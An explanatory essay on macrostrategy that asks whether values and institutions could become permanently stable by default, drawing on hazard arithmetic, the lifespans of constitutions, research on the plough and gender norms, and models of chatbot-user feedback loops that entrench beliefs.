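# Would values and institutions become permanently stable by default, or only through deliberate effort?

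## What it means for stability to arise by default

Values and institutions have changed throughout human history. Some people who study the long-term future think a society's values or institutions could one day stop changing for millions of years. They disagree about whether this would take a large, deliberate project or might follow more or less on its own from other things people want, such as longer lives and obedient machines. The question belongs to macrostrategy, the study of what shapes civilisation's long-run course. Much of the answer depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

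The fullest argument that permanence is possible comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) They argue that people with AGI could, with enough investment, build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. But they also say, in a short passage near the start, that extreme stability might not need much dedicated effort. Perhaps the world's values would stabilise by default, given four conditions together:

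1. Technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology, so that no new one can shake society up.
2. Human immortality, which would reduce cohort replacement: the change in a population's average views that happens because older people die and younger people with other views take their place.
3. Cheap and stable alignment of AGI with any goal. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.
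4. AI systems that are equally good at gaining resources and power whatever they ultimately want, so that no set of values wins out merely because it makes its holders stronger competitors.

Finnveden and colleagues call this combination "not very unlikely" but say little more about it, since their paper is about what is feasible. It deserves more attention because it affects who would have to want permanence for it to happen. If permanence takes a lot of deliberate effort, it will happen only if somebody powerful wants it and can get others to go along. But it could arrive without anyone having decided on it if it follows from conditions that people would welcome for other reasons.

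### Stability, lock-in and path-dependence

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This probability is what an observer would forecast after watching millions of civilisations like this one, but without being able to foresee things like the weather or the genes of people not yet born. It isn't anyone's personal guess, so an institution can be "50% likely to be very stable" when nobody yet knows whether it is the kind that lasts. Stability can also be selective. For example, an institution might withstand everything except a vote of its own citizens.

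Lock-in is an event that leaves far fewer likely long-run outcomes for some important feature of the world that was uncertain before. Human extinction would be one example. Another would be many independent groups of space settlers leaving in different directions, if nobody could coordinate them again afterwards.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, as the point where key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it depends on who has the ability to change what. If people build machines to run society and design them to oppose certain changes, the machines will be able to make those changes but never will, so it is unclear whether change counts as possible. The philosopher Will MacAskill makes the same objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*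 (2025), arguing that rulers who could remake society at any time but won't are among the main cases "lock-in" ought to cover. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their 2023 definition also has a drawback, which is that it puts a rash decision to freeze today's best guess in the same class as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

The term "lock-in" is still used in different ways. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses it only for civilisation entering a state, or the pull of a state, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In social science the word usually covers much shorter periods. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes lock-in as a stricter form of path dependency in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. Its examples include infrastructure and supply chains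 that have become too expensive to change. The 2023 sense works best for asking about defaults, because it allows a society to pass a point of lock-in while much is still changing. MacAskill's example is the United States or China becoming the dominant power after the creation of superintelligent AI. The dominant country's system of government might change dramatically afterwards, but the outcome of the contest could still have settled much about the long run.

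Path-dependence means that the later course of events depends on which of several possible earlier events happened. MacAskill regards lock-in as a high degree of path-dependence, with no sharp boundary between the two. Stability and path-dependence can each occur without the other. If every civilisation that thought hard enough arrived at the same morality and kept it, the result would be perfectly stable but would not depend on early accidents. Conversely, a battle can decide who rules a region for a century and have no predictable effect a thousand years later.

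### Values, institutions and power

*Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes values, institutional arrangements and distributions of power. Any one of these can stay fixed while another changes, so it helps to specify which is supposed to be stable.

Institutions can outlast the values they started with. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. This is value drift, a change in the values of a person, machine or society that its earlier values would not have endorsed. Values can also persist while power moves between their holders. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, imagines owners whose goals never change but whose wealth does, because some invested in Google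 and others in Pets.com. An immortal dictator who had a change of heart, by contrast, would keep power while their values drifted.

MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any particular person or regime. That seems right for judging how good the long-term future will be, but it means that evidence of a durable regime is only weak evidence of durable values.

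The distinction also exposes a gap in the four conditions for default stability, which seem better suited to keeping each agent's goals fixed than to keeping the same agents in power. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have made states unstable in the past: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies or social changes that favour new values, and rebellion from within. The conditions could help against the last three, but none of them prevents an invasion. Even if nobody's goals ever drift and no goal confers an advantage, one group can still conquer another, and the conquered group's values then lose their influence. Ruling that out requires a further condition. It could be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and the paper's main argument assumes something like one. It could also be defence-dominance, where holding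 territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than seizing it, which MacAskill thinks could freeze a balance of power between many groups.

### Who pays, and for what

Stability comes in three grades, according to how much anybody intended it.

Dedicated effort means spending resources specifically to make a value or institution last. Most of *AGI and Lock-in* is about this kind of effort, such as keeping backup copies of whole minds and using machines to test other machines for loyalty.

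By-product stability results when people pursue ordinary aims such as safety, property or a long life. Finnveden and colleagues describe one way it could happen. AGI could think far faster than humans, and if wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion, a person might live through many of them in a single year. Leaders who wanted only to survive and stay in office until a natural death would then have to make society much more stable. They might, for example, set up central enforcement of treaties and constant checks on important AI systems. Most of the effort would go into setting these up, so making society several orders of magnitude more stable might then take little more. Only at that last step would anyone need to care about the distant future.

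Unplanned stability is stability that nobody aims for or works to maintain. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how competition could produce it. At any given level of technology, some practices help the groups that adopt them outcompete others. While technology keeps changing quickly, the winning practices change too, and none has time to spread everywhere. If technology stagnated, a single set of practices could stay advantageous, and therefore dominant, indefinitely, even if almost no one would have chosen it. Hanson recognises the same route, and complains that MacAskill conflates it with the quite different case of an immortal power that takes over the world and imposes its values.

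Stability "by default" can mean either unplanned or by-product stability, however much effort or money it takes. If a society maintains expensive armies and police for its safety, any permanence they bring is a by-product. A founder who adds one line to a charter forbidding amendment has made a dedicated effort, though a tiny one. The passage in *AGI and Lock-in* moves quickly from suggesting that stability may take less effort to suggesting that it may come by default, but these are different claims supported by different evidence. If AGI made a society so rich that it could easily afford a dedicated project, that would support the first claim but not the second.

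Finnveden and colleagues think that getting powerful actors to agree is a considerably larger obstacle to a deliberate stability project than economic cost. Stability that arises as a by-product largely avoids this obstacle, because people who each protect their own property don't have to agree on what the world should look like in a million years.

### How small the yearly risk must be

Finnveden and colleagues say that value lock-in which ends before civilisation does is still worth discussing if it lasts for at least millions of years. That is a demanding standard, and some arithmetic shows how demanding. The hazard is the probability per year that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard is a constant h, the probability of surviving for T years is

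exp(−hT).

For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, h must be −ln(0.9) ÷ 1,000,000, or about one in ten million a year.

| Hazard per year | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | effectively zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 99% |

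The Aztec empire lasted for about a century. An institution with that average lifespan would need its hazard to fall by a factor of 100,000. Even a society whose values never drifted would miss the 90% mark if it remained as exposed to natural disasters as humanity is today. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes carry an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, which is ten times too high to meet that mark. They expect an AI civilisation to do much better, since it could keep copies of everything important across the Earth and run on power sources that work without sunlight.

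These figures assume a constant hazard, but hazards can fall, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure forty more, and so on. Seventeen such periods cover more than a million years. To have a 90% chance of getting through all seventeen, the government needs about a 99.4% chance of getting through each one. In the first decade, that requires a yearly hazard of around 1 in 1,700, which is far less demanding than one in ten million. With a 90% chance per period, though, it has only about a 17% chance of getting through them all. The doubling therefore makes it much easier to start toward permanence, but a moderately reliable government would still probably fail before the end. It also makes the grades of effort harder to tell apart, because at each step the rulers may be planning only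 for the next period.

Uncertainty about the hazard also matters, and one doesn't have to be confident in extreme stability to take it seriously. Suppose someone thinks an institution's annual hazard is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a hundred million. The institution's chance of surviving a million years is then just under 50%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the hazard is the smaller one. Using the average of the two hazards would wrongly put the chance near zero.

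### Whether a society must eventually settle

There is also an argument for eventual stability that needs no premise about AI. Finnveden and colleagues put it this way: if a society has some fixed probability of entering a stable state every year, then over long enough periods one should expect it to end up in one. Call the yearly chance p. The chance of having entered a permanent state within t years is

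1 − (1 − p)^t.

With p at 0.01%, the chance is about 63% after 10,000 years and over 99% after 50,000. MacAskill compares history so far to a spinning roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball drops into a slot. Tomasik compares it to a golf ball that moves at random until it falls into a hole, but adds that the ball might never fall in or might easily be knocked out again.

Tomasik's caveats are the right ones to press. The second is that a society may be able to leave the settled state. If its yearly chance of entering that state is p and its yearly chance of leaving is q, then in the long run it spends a fraction p ÷ (p + q) of its time there. With p at 0.01%, the society is in the settled state about 9% of the time if that state lasts a thousand years on average, and over 99.9% of the time if it lasts ten million. The result therefore depends heavily on q, which is the same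 hazard as before, and the argument gives no reason to think that q is small.

The yearly chance p might also shrink. If it starts at 0.01% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the chances over all future years add up to about 1%, and the society will probably never settle. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if stable states that were once reasonably likely become permanently very unlikely, some minimal stabilisation has already happened. This is fair, but it doesn't amount to much, because only the absence of lock-in has become stable. Values and institutions could go on changing within that limit for as long as anyone exists to hold them.

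A society could also die out before it settles, and extinction is permanent too. If the yearly chance of settling is p and the yearly chance of extinction is e, the probability that the society settles first is p ÷ (p + e). With p still at 0.01%, this is about 99% if e is one in a million, and about 9% if e is one in a thousand.

Even if the argument is right about all of this, its formula has no term for effort. A yearly chance of 0.01% could mean that the right conditions arise by accident about once in 10,000 years, or that some faction completes an enormous project to freeze society about that often. Either way, the chance of stability within 10,000 years is 63%. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect stability eventually, but none to expect it by default.

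### Where the main writers lean

Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano lean towards thinking that stability would take fairly little effort. Finnveden and colleagues say only that default stabilisation seems plausible. MacAskill goes further. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover, and he holds that path-dependence would occur "by default" if settlers in space could easily defend their star systems. Christiano argued in 2014 that machines could take on their owners' values more faithfully than children or employees do, so the distribution of values might drift less, but Tomasik quotes him as not thinking the argument too likely to be true. Hanson and Tomasik lean towards expecting values to keep drifting. Hanson notes that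 software is immortal in the same sense as AGI, yet still rots, and elsewhere he expects that even AIs with well-protected values would drift through competition and shifts of influence. Tomasik thinks that preserving goals is probably hard, especially if future AI is a society of interacting parts with no single statement of its goals, and that AGI could even speed up drift because software is so much easier to edit than brains. The two sides disagree less than these positions suggest, since Tomasik finds the question very unclear and much of Hanson's doubt is about whether any one power will take over the world.

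### Four questions to ask of any case

General arguments don't settle the matter, so it makes sense to look at particular cases. One can put the same four questions to an old constitution, a ruler who never ages or a fleet of settlers leaving the solar system:

1. What stays fixed? It may be a value, an institution or a distribution of power, and evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.
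2. Who paid for that, and why? The answer separates dedicated effort from by-products, and both from stability that nobody sought.
3. What could still change it? Some arrangements are open to nothing but the decisions of a few people, while others are exposed to every war and invention.
4. For how long could it last? A practice that has survived for two thousand years is impressive by historical standards, and it has covered 0.2% of a million years.

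## Written constitutions and the plough: planned and unplanned persistence in history

People who write constitutions usually mean them to last. Early farmers who took up the plough did not intend to shape women's work thousands of years later, yet some economists think the plough still affects it. Social scientists have measured how well constitutions and the plough's effects have persisted, and comparing the two helps to show how much deliberate effort matters.

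### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) introduced a dataset on when national constitutions began and ended and what they contained. It covers some 760 constitutions since the US one took effect in 1789, according to the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007). There, the law professor Tom Ginsburg remarks that "there is a lot of infant mortality".

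*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the follow-up book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. (The publisher's description says "nine", which looks like a misprint.) By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson, who thought the dead should not rule the living, proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

The mean in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* is 17 years, which is lower than the median. This is odd, because when many constitutions end early and a few last very long, the mean is normally higher than the median. The most likely explanation is that constitutions still in force were counted differently in the two figures.

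If the hazard is constant, a median lifespan of m years implies a yearly hazard of ln 2 ÷ m, and a mean lifespan of m years implies 1 ÷ m.

| Lifespan | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 19 years, all constitutions | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Mean of 17 years, all constitutions | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean of 12.4 years, Latin America | 8.1% | 0.03% |
| Mean of about 10 years, Africa | 10% | 0.005% |

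Mistaking the 19 years for a mean would give an annual hazard of about 5% and a 0.5% chance of lasting a century. The difference hardly matters for permanence, because every hazard in the table is at least 300,000 times too high to make surviving a million years likely.

Elkins and colleagues theorize that the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious executive, and they found that wars and other crises also end constitutions. But they also found that good design can lower the risk substantially. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, gave more groups a stake, or went into more detail.

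A constitution can outlast the values written into it. One that is easy to amend survives partly by giving up some of its content. Even the US Constitution, which is hard to amend, has 27 amendments, including ones that abolished slavery and gave women the vote. The document has stayed in force without preserving all the values of 1789.

### Why the US Constitution has lasted

The US Constitution is 237 years old. With a constant hazard of 3.6% a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 5,700, and with a hazard of 5.9% it is about one in a million. Even among 760 constitutions, one such survivor would be surprising. The US case therefore counts against the assumption that all constitutions face the same hazard throughout their lives.

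That assumption was not very plausible, because the regional averages suggest that hazards differ between countries. When hazards differ, the average hazard of the survivors falls with age. Suppose nine in ten new constitutions have a yearly hazard of 5% and one in ten has a hazard of 0.5%. The average starts at about 4.6%. After a century, the average among the survivors is about 0.9%, because most of the fragile constitutions have ended, even though no individual constitution has become safer.

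A constitution might also become safer as people grow attached to it. Zachary Elkins, one of the political scientists behind the dataset, says the American public enshrined theirs quickly. We can't tell from its age alone which explanation is right, and both are compatible with a hazard far too high for permanence. A constitution with a hazard of 1.3% a year would still have about a 5% chance of reaching 237 years. The US Constitution is the oldest of several hundred, so we should expect it to have been lucky.

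### Unamendable clauses and foreign armies

Some drafters try to protect parts of a constitution by forbidding anyone to amend them. The US Constitution has a weak version, under which no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 has a stronger one, which protects human dignity, democracy and the federal system from any amendment. Its drafters had in mind the disaster of 1933, when the German parliament, under heavy intimidation, used the Weimar Constitution's own amendment procedure to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

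The German clause has held for 77 years. Mexico's 1824 constitution forbade any change to the country's religion, its federal form of government and several other things, but twelve years later Mexico adopted a new constitution that ended the federal system.

The Mexican case shows the limits of the method. An unamendable clause is easy to write, but it blocks only lawful amendment, not a coup, a revolution, or an assembly that writes a new constitution. The Basic Law's last article provides for the German people to replace the whole document. Such a clause might also backfire if constitutions last longer when people can amend them, because people who can't remove one clause they hate have more reason to throw out the whole constitution.

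Constitutional clauses don't bind foreign armies either. Finnveden and colleagues' Forethought paper gives Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, as a central example of a state that outsiders destroyed. The regime had crushed most organised opposition at home, so its internal controls were strong by historical standards, but they didn't protect it from the Allied armies. It had also created much of the danger itself by invading its neighbours. A regime's values can therefore make its destruction more likely, and a regime that glorifies conquest is unlikely to become permanent unless it wins everywhere.

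Outsiders can unsettle a state without invading it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. They also give the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government took them up again, presumably because it feared having to fight well-equipped foreigners.

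A world government would remove these dangers. Finnveden and colleagues point out that one has been technologically possible for only a short time, so its absence so far is little evidence about whether one will form. That is a fair point about feasibility, but it doesn't show that states would become safe from each other by default, because building a world government would take enormous effort.

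### What the plough may have left behind

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that differences in women's roles go back to how people's ancestors farmed. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal that pulls it. It also leaves less weeding, which was mostly done by women and children, and is harder than hoeing to combine with childcare. So in plough societies men tended to work in the fields and women in the home, and people came to believe that women naturally belonged in the home. According to Boserup's theory, this belief persisted after the farming that produced it had ended.

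Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this idea. They started from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they lived before industrialisation. It has information about ploughs for 1,156 of them, of which 159 used one. The economists matched each group to the languages people speak today and combined the result with a map of the world's population. This let them estimate what share of each country's people descend from plough users:

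plough share = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × 1 if its ancestors ploughed, 0 if they didn't).

They then compared countries by the share of people descended from plough users, adjusting for present income and for ancestral conditions such as climate, domesticated animals and political development. In a country where everyone descends from plough users, the share of women who are in the labour force is about 12 percentage points lower than in a country where nobody does. The average across countries is 51%. The share of firms with a woman among the main owners is 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament is 5 points lower.

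These effects are large, but they leave most of the differences between countries unexplained. Plough ancestry accounts for about 6% of the variation in women's labour force participation, 11% in firm ownership and 3% in parliamentary seats.

### Did the plough cause it?

Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that the plough helps more with wheat, barley and rye, where preparing a lot of land quickly is valuable, than with sorghum and millet. Both kinds of cereal are ancient and give similar yields. The economists used soil and climate data to work out which of these crops would grow within 200 kilometres of each group's historical home, whatever people there actually planted. They then used only the part of plough use that crop suitability predicts. This method, called instrumental variables,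 gave an even larger effect on women's participation, about 22 points.

The method works only if the type of cereal affects women's roles solely through the plough, and one result casts doubt on that. Land suited to sorghum and millet hardly predicts whether people used the plough, but it predicts participation by women today that is about 19 points higher. The plough can't explain that difference, so something else about those places seems to matter, and the 22-point estimate deserves less trust than the simpler comparison.

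The test on the children of immigrants is more persuasive, because migrants bring their beliefs with them but leave their country's laws and labour markets behind. Alesina and colleagues compared women living in the same US state whose parents were born abroad, adjusting for education and age. Daughters of parents from plough countries were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Among married women the gap was 9 to 14 percentage points, and the husband's ancestry mattered too.

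| Comparison | Estimated effect of plough ancestry on women's labour force participation |
|---|---|
| Between countries | 12 points lower |
| Between countries, using crop suitability | 22 points lower |
| Between districts of the same country | No clear effect |
| Between ethnic groups in the same district, eight countries | 4 points lower on average |
| Between daughters of immigrants to the United States | 4 to 6 points lower |

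The effect on immigrants' daughters is between a third and a half of the effect between countries, so Alesina and colleagues suggest that inherited beliefs account for roughly that fraction of the total. They found a similar fraction in Europe when they asked immigrants' children whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. However, the European estimate falls by about half without adjusting for how rich the parents' country is. Immigrants are also not typical of the people they come from, and those who live close together may recreate some of the institutions they left.

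The comparisons within countries are mixed. Between districts of the same country, plough ancestry is still associated with less equal attitudes, but its effect on whether women work disappears. Census data from eight countries, which record each person's ethnic group, show the expected effect in all but Mongolia and the Philippines. The Mongolian result is easy to explain, because herding fed most people there and farming mattered little. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily explain the Philippine result.

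### How a norm passes from parents to children

Alesina and colleagues offer three explanations for why a belief might survive after the farming that encouraged it has gone. People may build the belief into laws on property, voting or parental leave, which then make it more useful to hold. A society that keeps women at home may specialise in industries that depend on machinery or muscle and so offer women less work. Beliefs may also be slow to change because people use them as rules of thumb instead of working out the best choice each time.

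Economists have a simple model of the family's part in this, which Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier developed. A parent succeeds in passing on a value with some probability d. If the parent fails, the child copies somebody at random from the wider society. When a share q of society holds the value, a child whose parents hold it will also hold it with probability d + (1 − d)q. Across the whole society, the share in the next generation is

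q + q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂),

where d₁ is the success rate of parents who hold the value and d₂ that of parents who don't.

If the two success rates are equal, the share stays at its starting value, so two separate societies could keep different norms indefinitely without anyone planning it. When people from the two societies mix, the gap between their descendants is multiplied by d each generation. If d is 0.4, only about 1% of the gap is left after five generations. Families alone therefore can't sustain a difference for long among people who live together, which is why laws, industries and separate communities matter so much.

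In the model, both values can also persist if parents in a minority try harder to pass on theirs because their children meet few other people who share it. In that case, d rises as a value becomes rarer.

This makes the plough only a partial example of unplanned stability. Nobody meant to set a norm for the following centuries, but people put a lot of work into maintaining gender norms for their own reasons. Parents correct their daughters, employers turn women away and legislators pass laws. "By-product stability" is a better term for the result.

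### Is the statistical trace real?

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly questions the research that links distant history to the present. Kelly starts from the fact that neighbouring places resemble each other. A map of average income across a region therefore has broad areas of high and low values, and so does a map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials. A few broad areas on the two maps will often line up by accident. A standard statistical test treats every town as a separate piece of evidence, so it counts one coincidence hundreds of times.

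Kelly generated pairs of unrelated random patterns in which nearby points have similar values. With 200 points and fairly strong similarity between neighbours, nearly half of the pairs looked significantly related by the usual standard, when only 5% should have. Kelly then checked 27 published studies against random patterns of this kind, and only about a quarter of the results held up. The plough study fell somewhere in the middle, with a random pattern explaining the modern outcome better than plough ancestry did in about one in ten simulations.

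Effect sizes can be inflated as well as significance. Kelly, in *Understanding Persistence*, applied three checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

Conley and Kelly (2024) used better methods to repeat the exercise on 30 studies in a later paper, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. In the original plough analysis, the reported probability of a link this strong arising by chance was below 1 in 1,000. Conley and Kelly replaced plough ancestry with random patterns that had a similar geographical structure, and these did at least as well about 3% of the time. The figure rose to 8.5% once they also adjusted for world region and distance from the equator. When they applied their full method to all 30 studies, only two effects remained significant at the usual 5% level.

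Conley and Kelly conclude that the effects of history might be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". They do not claim to have refuted the other studies, and they stress that one fragile result doesn't make every other result in the same paper fragile.

The plough study can still be defended, because its case doesn't rest on one comparison between countries. The results hold without Europe and its settler offshoots, and also without sub-Saharan Africa. They also hold on average between people of different ethnic groups in the same district, where a broad geographical trend is a less obvious explanation. The immigrant results are weaker than they seem. Although the women all live in one country, their plough ancestry depends on where their parents came from, and neighbouring countries of origin resemble each other in many ways besides farming. Overall,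 the plough plausibly had some lasting effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

### Do norms really last longer than constitutions?

Some norms probably outlast most constitutions, even though constitutions have drafters and courts to protect them. But the comparison is biased in favour of norms. Elkins and colleagues counted constitutions that failed as well as those that lasted, whereas economists chose to study the plough because they already had reason to think it had a lasting effect. Nobody has a list of the norms that old ways of farming produced and that have since disappeared.

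The standard of survival is also stricter for constitutions than for norms. A constitution no longer counts as surviving once another replaces it, even if the new one copies half of its articles, while a norm counts as long as statisticians can still detect a trace of it. Many replaced constitutions would count as surviving by the standard used for norms.

It is also hard to say how long the plough's influence has lasted. The historian Fernand Braudel dated the plough's adoption in Mesopotamia to around the fourth millennium BC, so the norm could be some 6,000 years old there. But Alesina and colleagues don't know when most groups adopted it. Most of the descriptions of traditional life in the Ethnographic Atlas date from between 1900 and 1950, so for many groups the data can't show that a norm has lasted more than about a century.

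Even where the effect is real, only the difference between societies has persisted, and the norms themselves have changed a great deal. Among American women aged 35 to 44, participation in the labour force rose 21 points between 1950 and 1970, from 25% to 46%. That is much larger than the 12-point gap between countries that the plough supposedly explains. Alesina and colleagues found a similar gap in data from the 1950s and 1960s, so countries seem to have kept some of their relative positions while many of them changed.

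The model of parents and children suggests that a value would be hard to sustain for a million years this way. Suppose parents who reject a value are one percentage point more successful at passing on their view than parents who hold it. The value's share of society then falls from 90% to 10% in about 440 generations, or 11,000 years. For the value to last a million years, that disadvantage would have to stay extremely close to zero throughout, or something would have to reliably raise its share again whenever it fell.

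## Chatbots that repeat their users' beliefs back to them

A feedback loop between chatbots and their users might keep beliefs in place without anyone working at it, whereas parents, employers and legislators all work to maintain gender norms.

Companies train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text that people have written and on people's ratings of earlier answers. The models therefore tend to reproduce beliefs common in that material. Users adopt some of these beliefs from the models' answers, and what they then write and rate becomes training material for the next models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this feedback loop could entrench existing beliefs and make false ones permanent. This could happen without anyone intending it, since the companies only want to sell a useful product and the users only want answers.

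### When a group settles on a false belief

In the formal model of Qiu and colleagues, a group of people and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person takes a measurement with some random error and combines it with the chatbot's latest estimate. The chatbot then combines everyone's estimates and sends back the result. Each estimate has a confidence level, and those with higher confidence get more weight.

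The only mistake people in the model make is treating the chatbot as an independent source. Its estimate already includes their own evidence, so they count that evidence twice. They then report the result to the chatbot and count the same evidence again in later rounds.

How much this matters depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. If there are N − 1 people, the group settles on a false value whenever

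(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence grows each time it travels from the people to the chatbot and back. If it is above 1, confidence based on old evidence grows exponentially, and new measurements soon make no difference. If it is 1 or less, the group eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, the group locks in a false value if both weights are just over 0.1.

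Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but they note that people tend to give each person's view less weight in a larger group. That could make the condition much harder to meet. If the chatbot averages its users' views instead of adding up their evidence, λ₁ is 1 ÷ (N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

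"False" here only means not exactly right, so the result is also less alarming than it sounds. The group settles near an average of its early measurements. If a million people make independent errors, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by about a thousandth as much as a typical person. The group ends up badly wrong only if people's early errors are in the same direction, as they would be with a shared prejudice. If trust later fell enough to bring the weights below the threshold, the equations imply that the excess confidence would fade and new measurements would lead the group back to the truth.

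### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies opinions on four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One topic was whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted a supposed expert, which was the same model drawing its views from theirs. Opinions on all four topics gathered near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 were opposite stances.

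This is weak evidence about people. The agents were instructed to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex, which could push them towards extremes. They also never received new evidence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

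### Did ChatGPT users' messages become less varied?

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

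To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch containing both. If the whole tree has T concepts and that branch has B, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T ÷ B) ÷ log T.

The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, it is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of a thousand.

| Test on concepts about morality, politics or religion | Result |
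|---|---|
| Trend over the year in messages to GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the year in messages to GPT-3.5 | Diversity rose |
| Change in trend at three version updates | Downward each time |
| Change in heavy users' messages after updates | Downward, but not quite statistically significant |

Qiu and colleagues plot the changes in trend at the updates but don't report their size. For the most active 1% of users, they do report that each update was associated with a fall of 0.106 in one alternative measure of topic diversity and 0.101 in another. The units appear to be standard deviations, which would make both drops small. All six measures tried on these users fell, but only those two falls were statistically significant.

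Other things could explain the drops. The method assumes that anything else affecting diversity changes smoothly, so a sudden change in who used the site, or for what, could bias the result. The comparison of heavy users adjusts for who they were and for time, but Qiu and colleagues say they still aren't certain why the drops happened. A new version might also change what people type even if it learned nothing from them, for example by answering well enough that they ask fewer follow-up questions. The timing therefore suggests that updates matter, but not that training on users' beliefs is the reason. The study also measures messages rather than beliefs, and somebody who asks a chatbot about fewer moral topics may not have changed their mind about any of them.

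### Personal assistants and changing norms

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a version of the loop in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, based on past behaviour, and pulls the user towards it. The pull is therefore towards values the user used to hold. Meanwhile, users learn from experience which values suit their changing circumstances.

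If circumstances change at a constant speed v, the user's values trail behind them by

(v ÷ w) × (1 + p ÷ r),

where w is how quickly the user learns from experience, p is the strength of the assistant's pull, and r is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. In the standard settings p equals r, so the assistant doubles the lag. The user's values still change as fast as the circumstances do, though, so the assistant delays change without stopping it.

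An assistant's pull also slows its user's adjustment to a sudden change in circumstances. With the standard settings, the equations imply that a user closes half the resulting gap in about 14 steps if the assistant exerts no pull, about 25 with the standard pull of 0.1, and about 80 with a pull of 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues describe a strongly influenced population as trapped in outdated values, but they also prove that any such gap eventually closes in their basic model.

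When an assistant learns more from its users, the effects are opposite in the two models. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a false belief becomes more likely to stick, because the group grows more confident each time the assistant repeats the group's own evidence back to it. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the lag shrinks, because the assistant's estimate is less out of date and nobody's confidence builds up.

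The lag can also spread through institutions. Suppose institutions move towards the average person's values at rate k, and that they form part of the circumstances to which people adapt. People who change slowly then slow down their institutions, which gives them less reason to change. The speed of change becomes

v ÷ (1 + (k ÷ w) × (1 + p ÷ r)),

where v is now the speed that outside forces alone would produce. If k equals w, society changes at half that speed when assistants have no influence, and at a third of it with the standard settings. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", but the speed never reaches zero.

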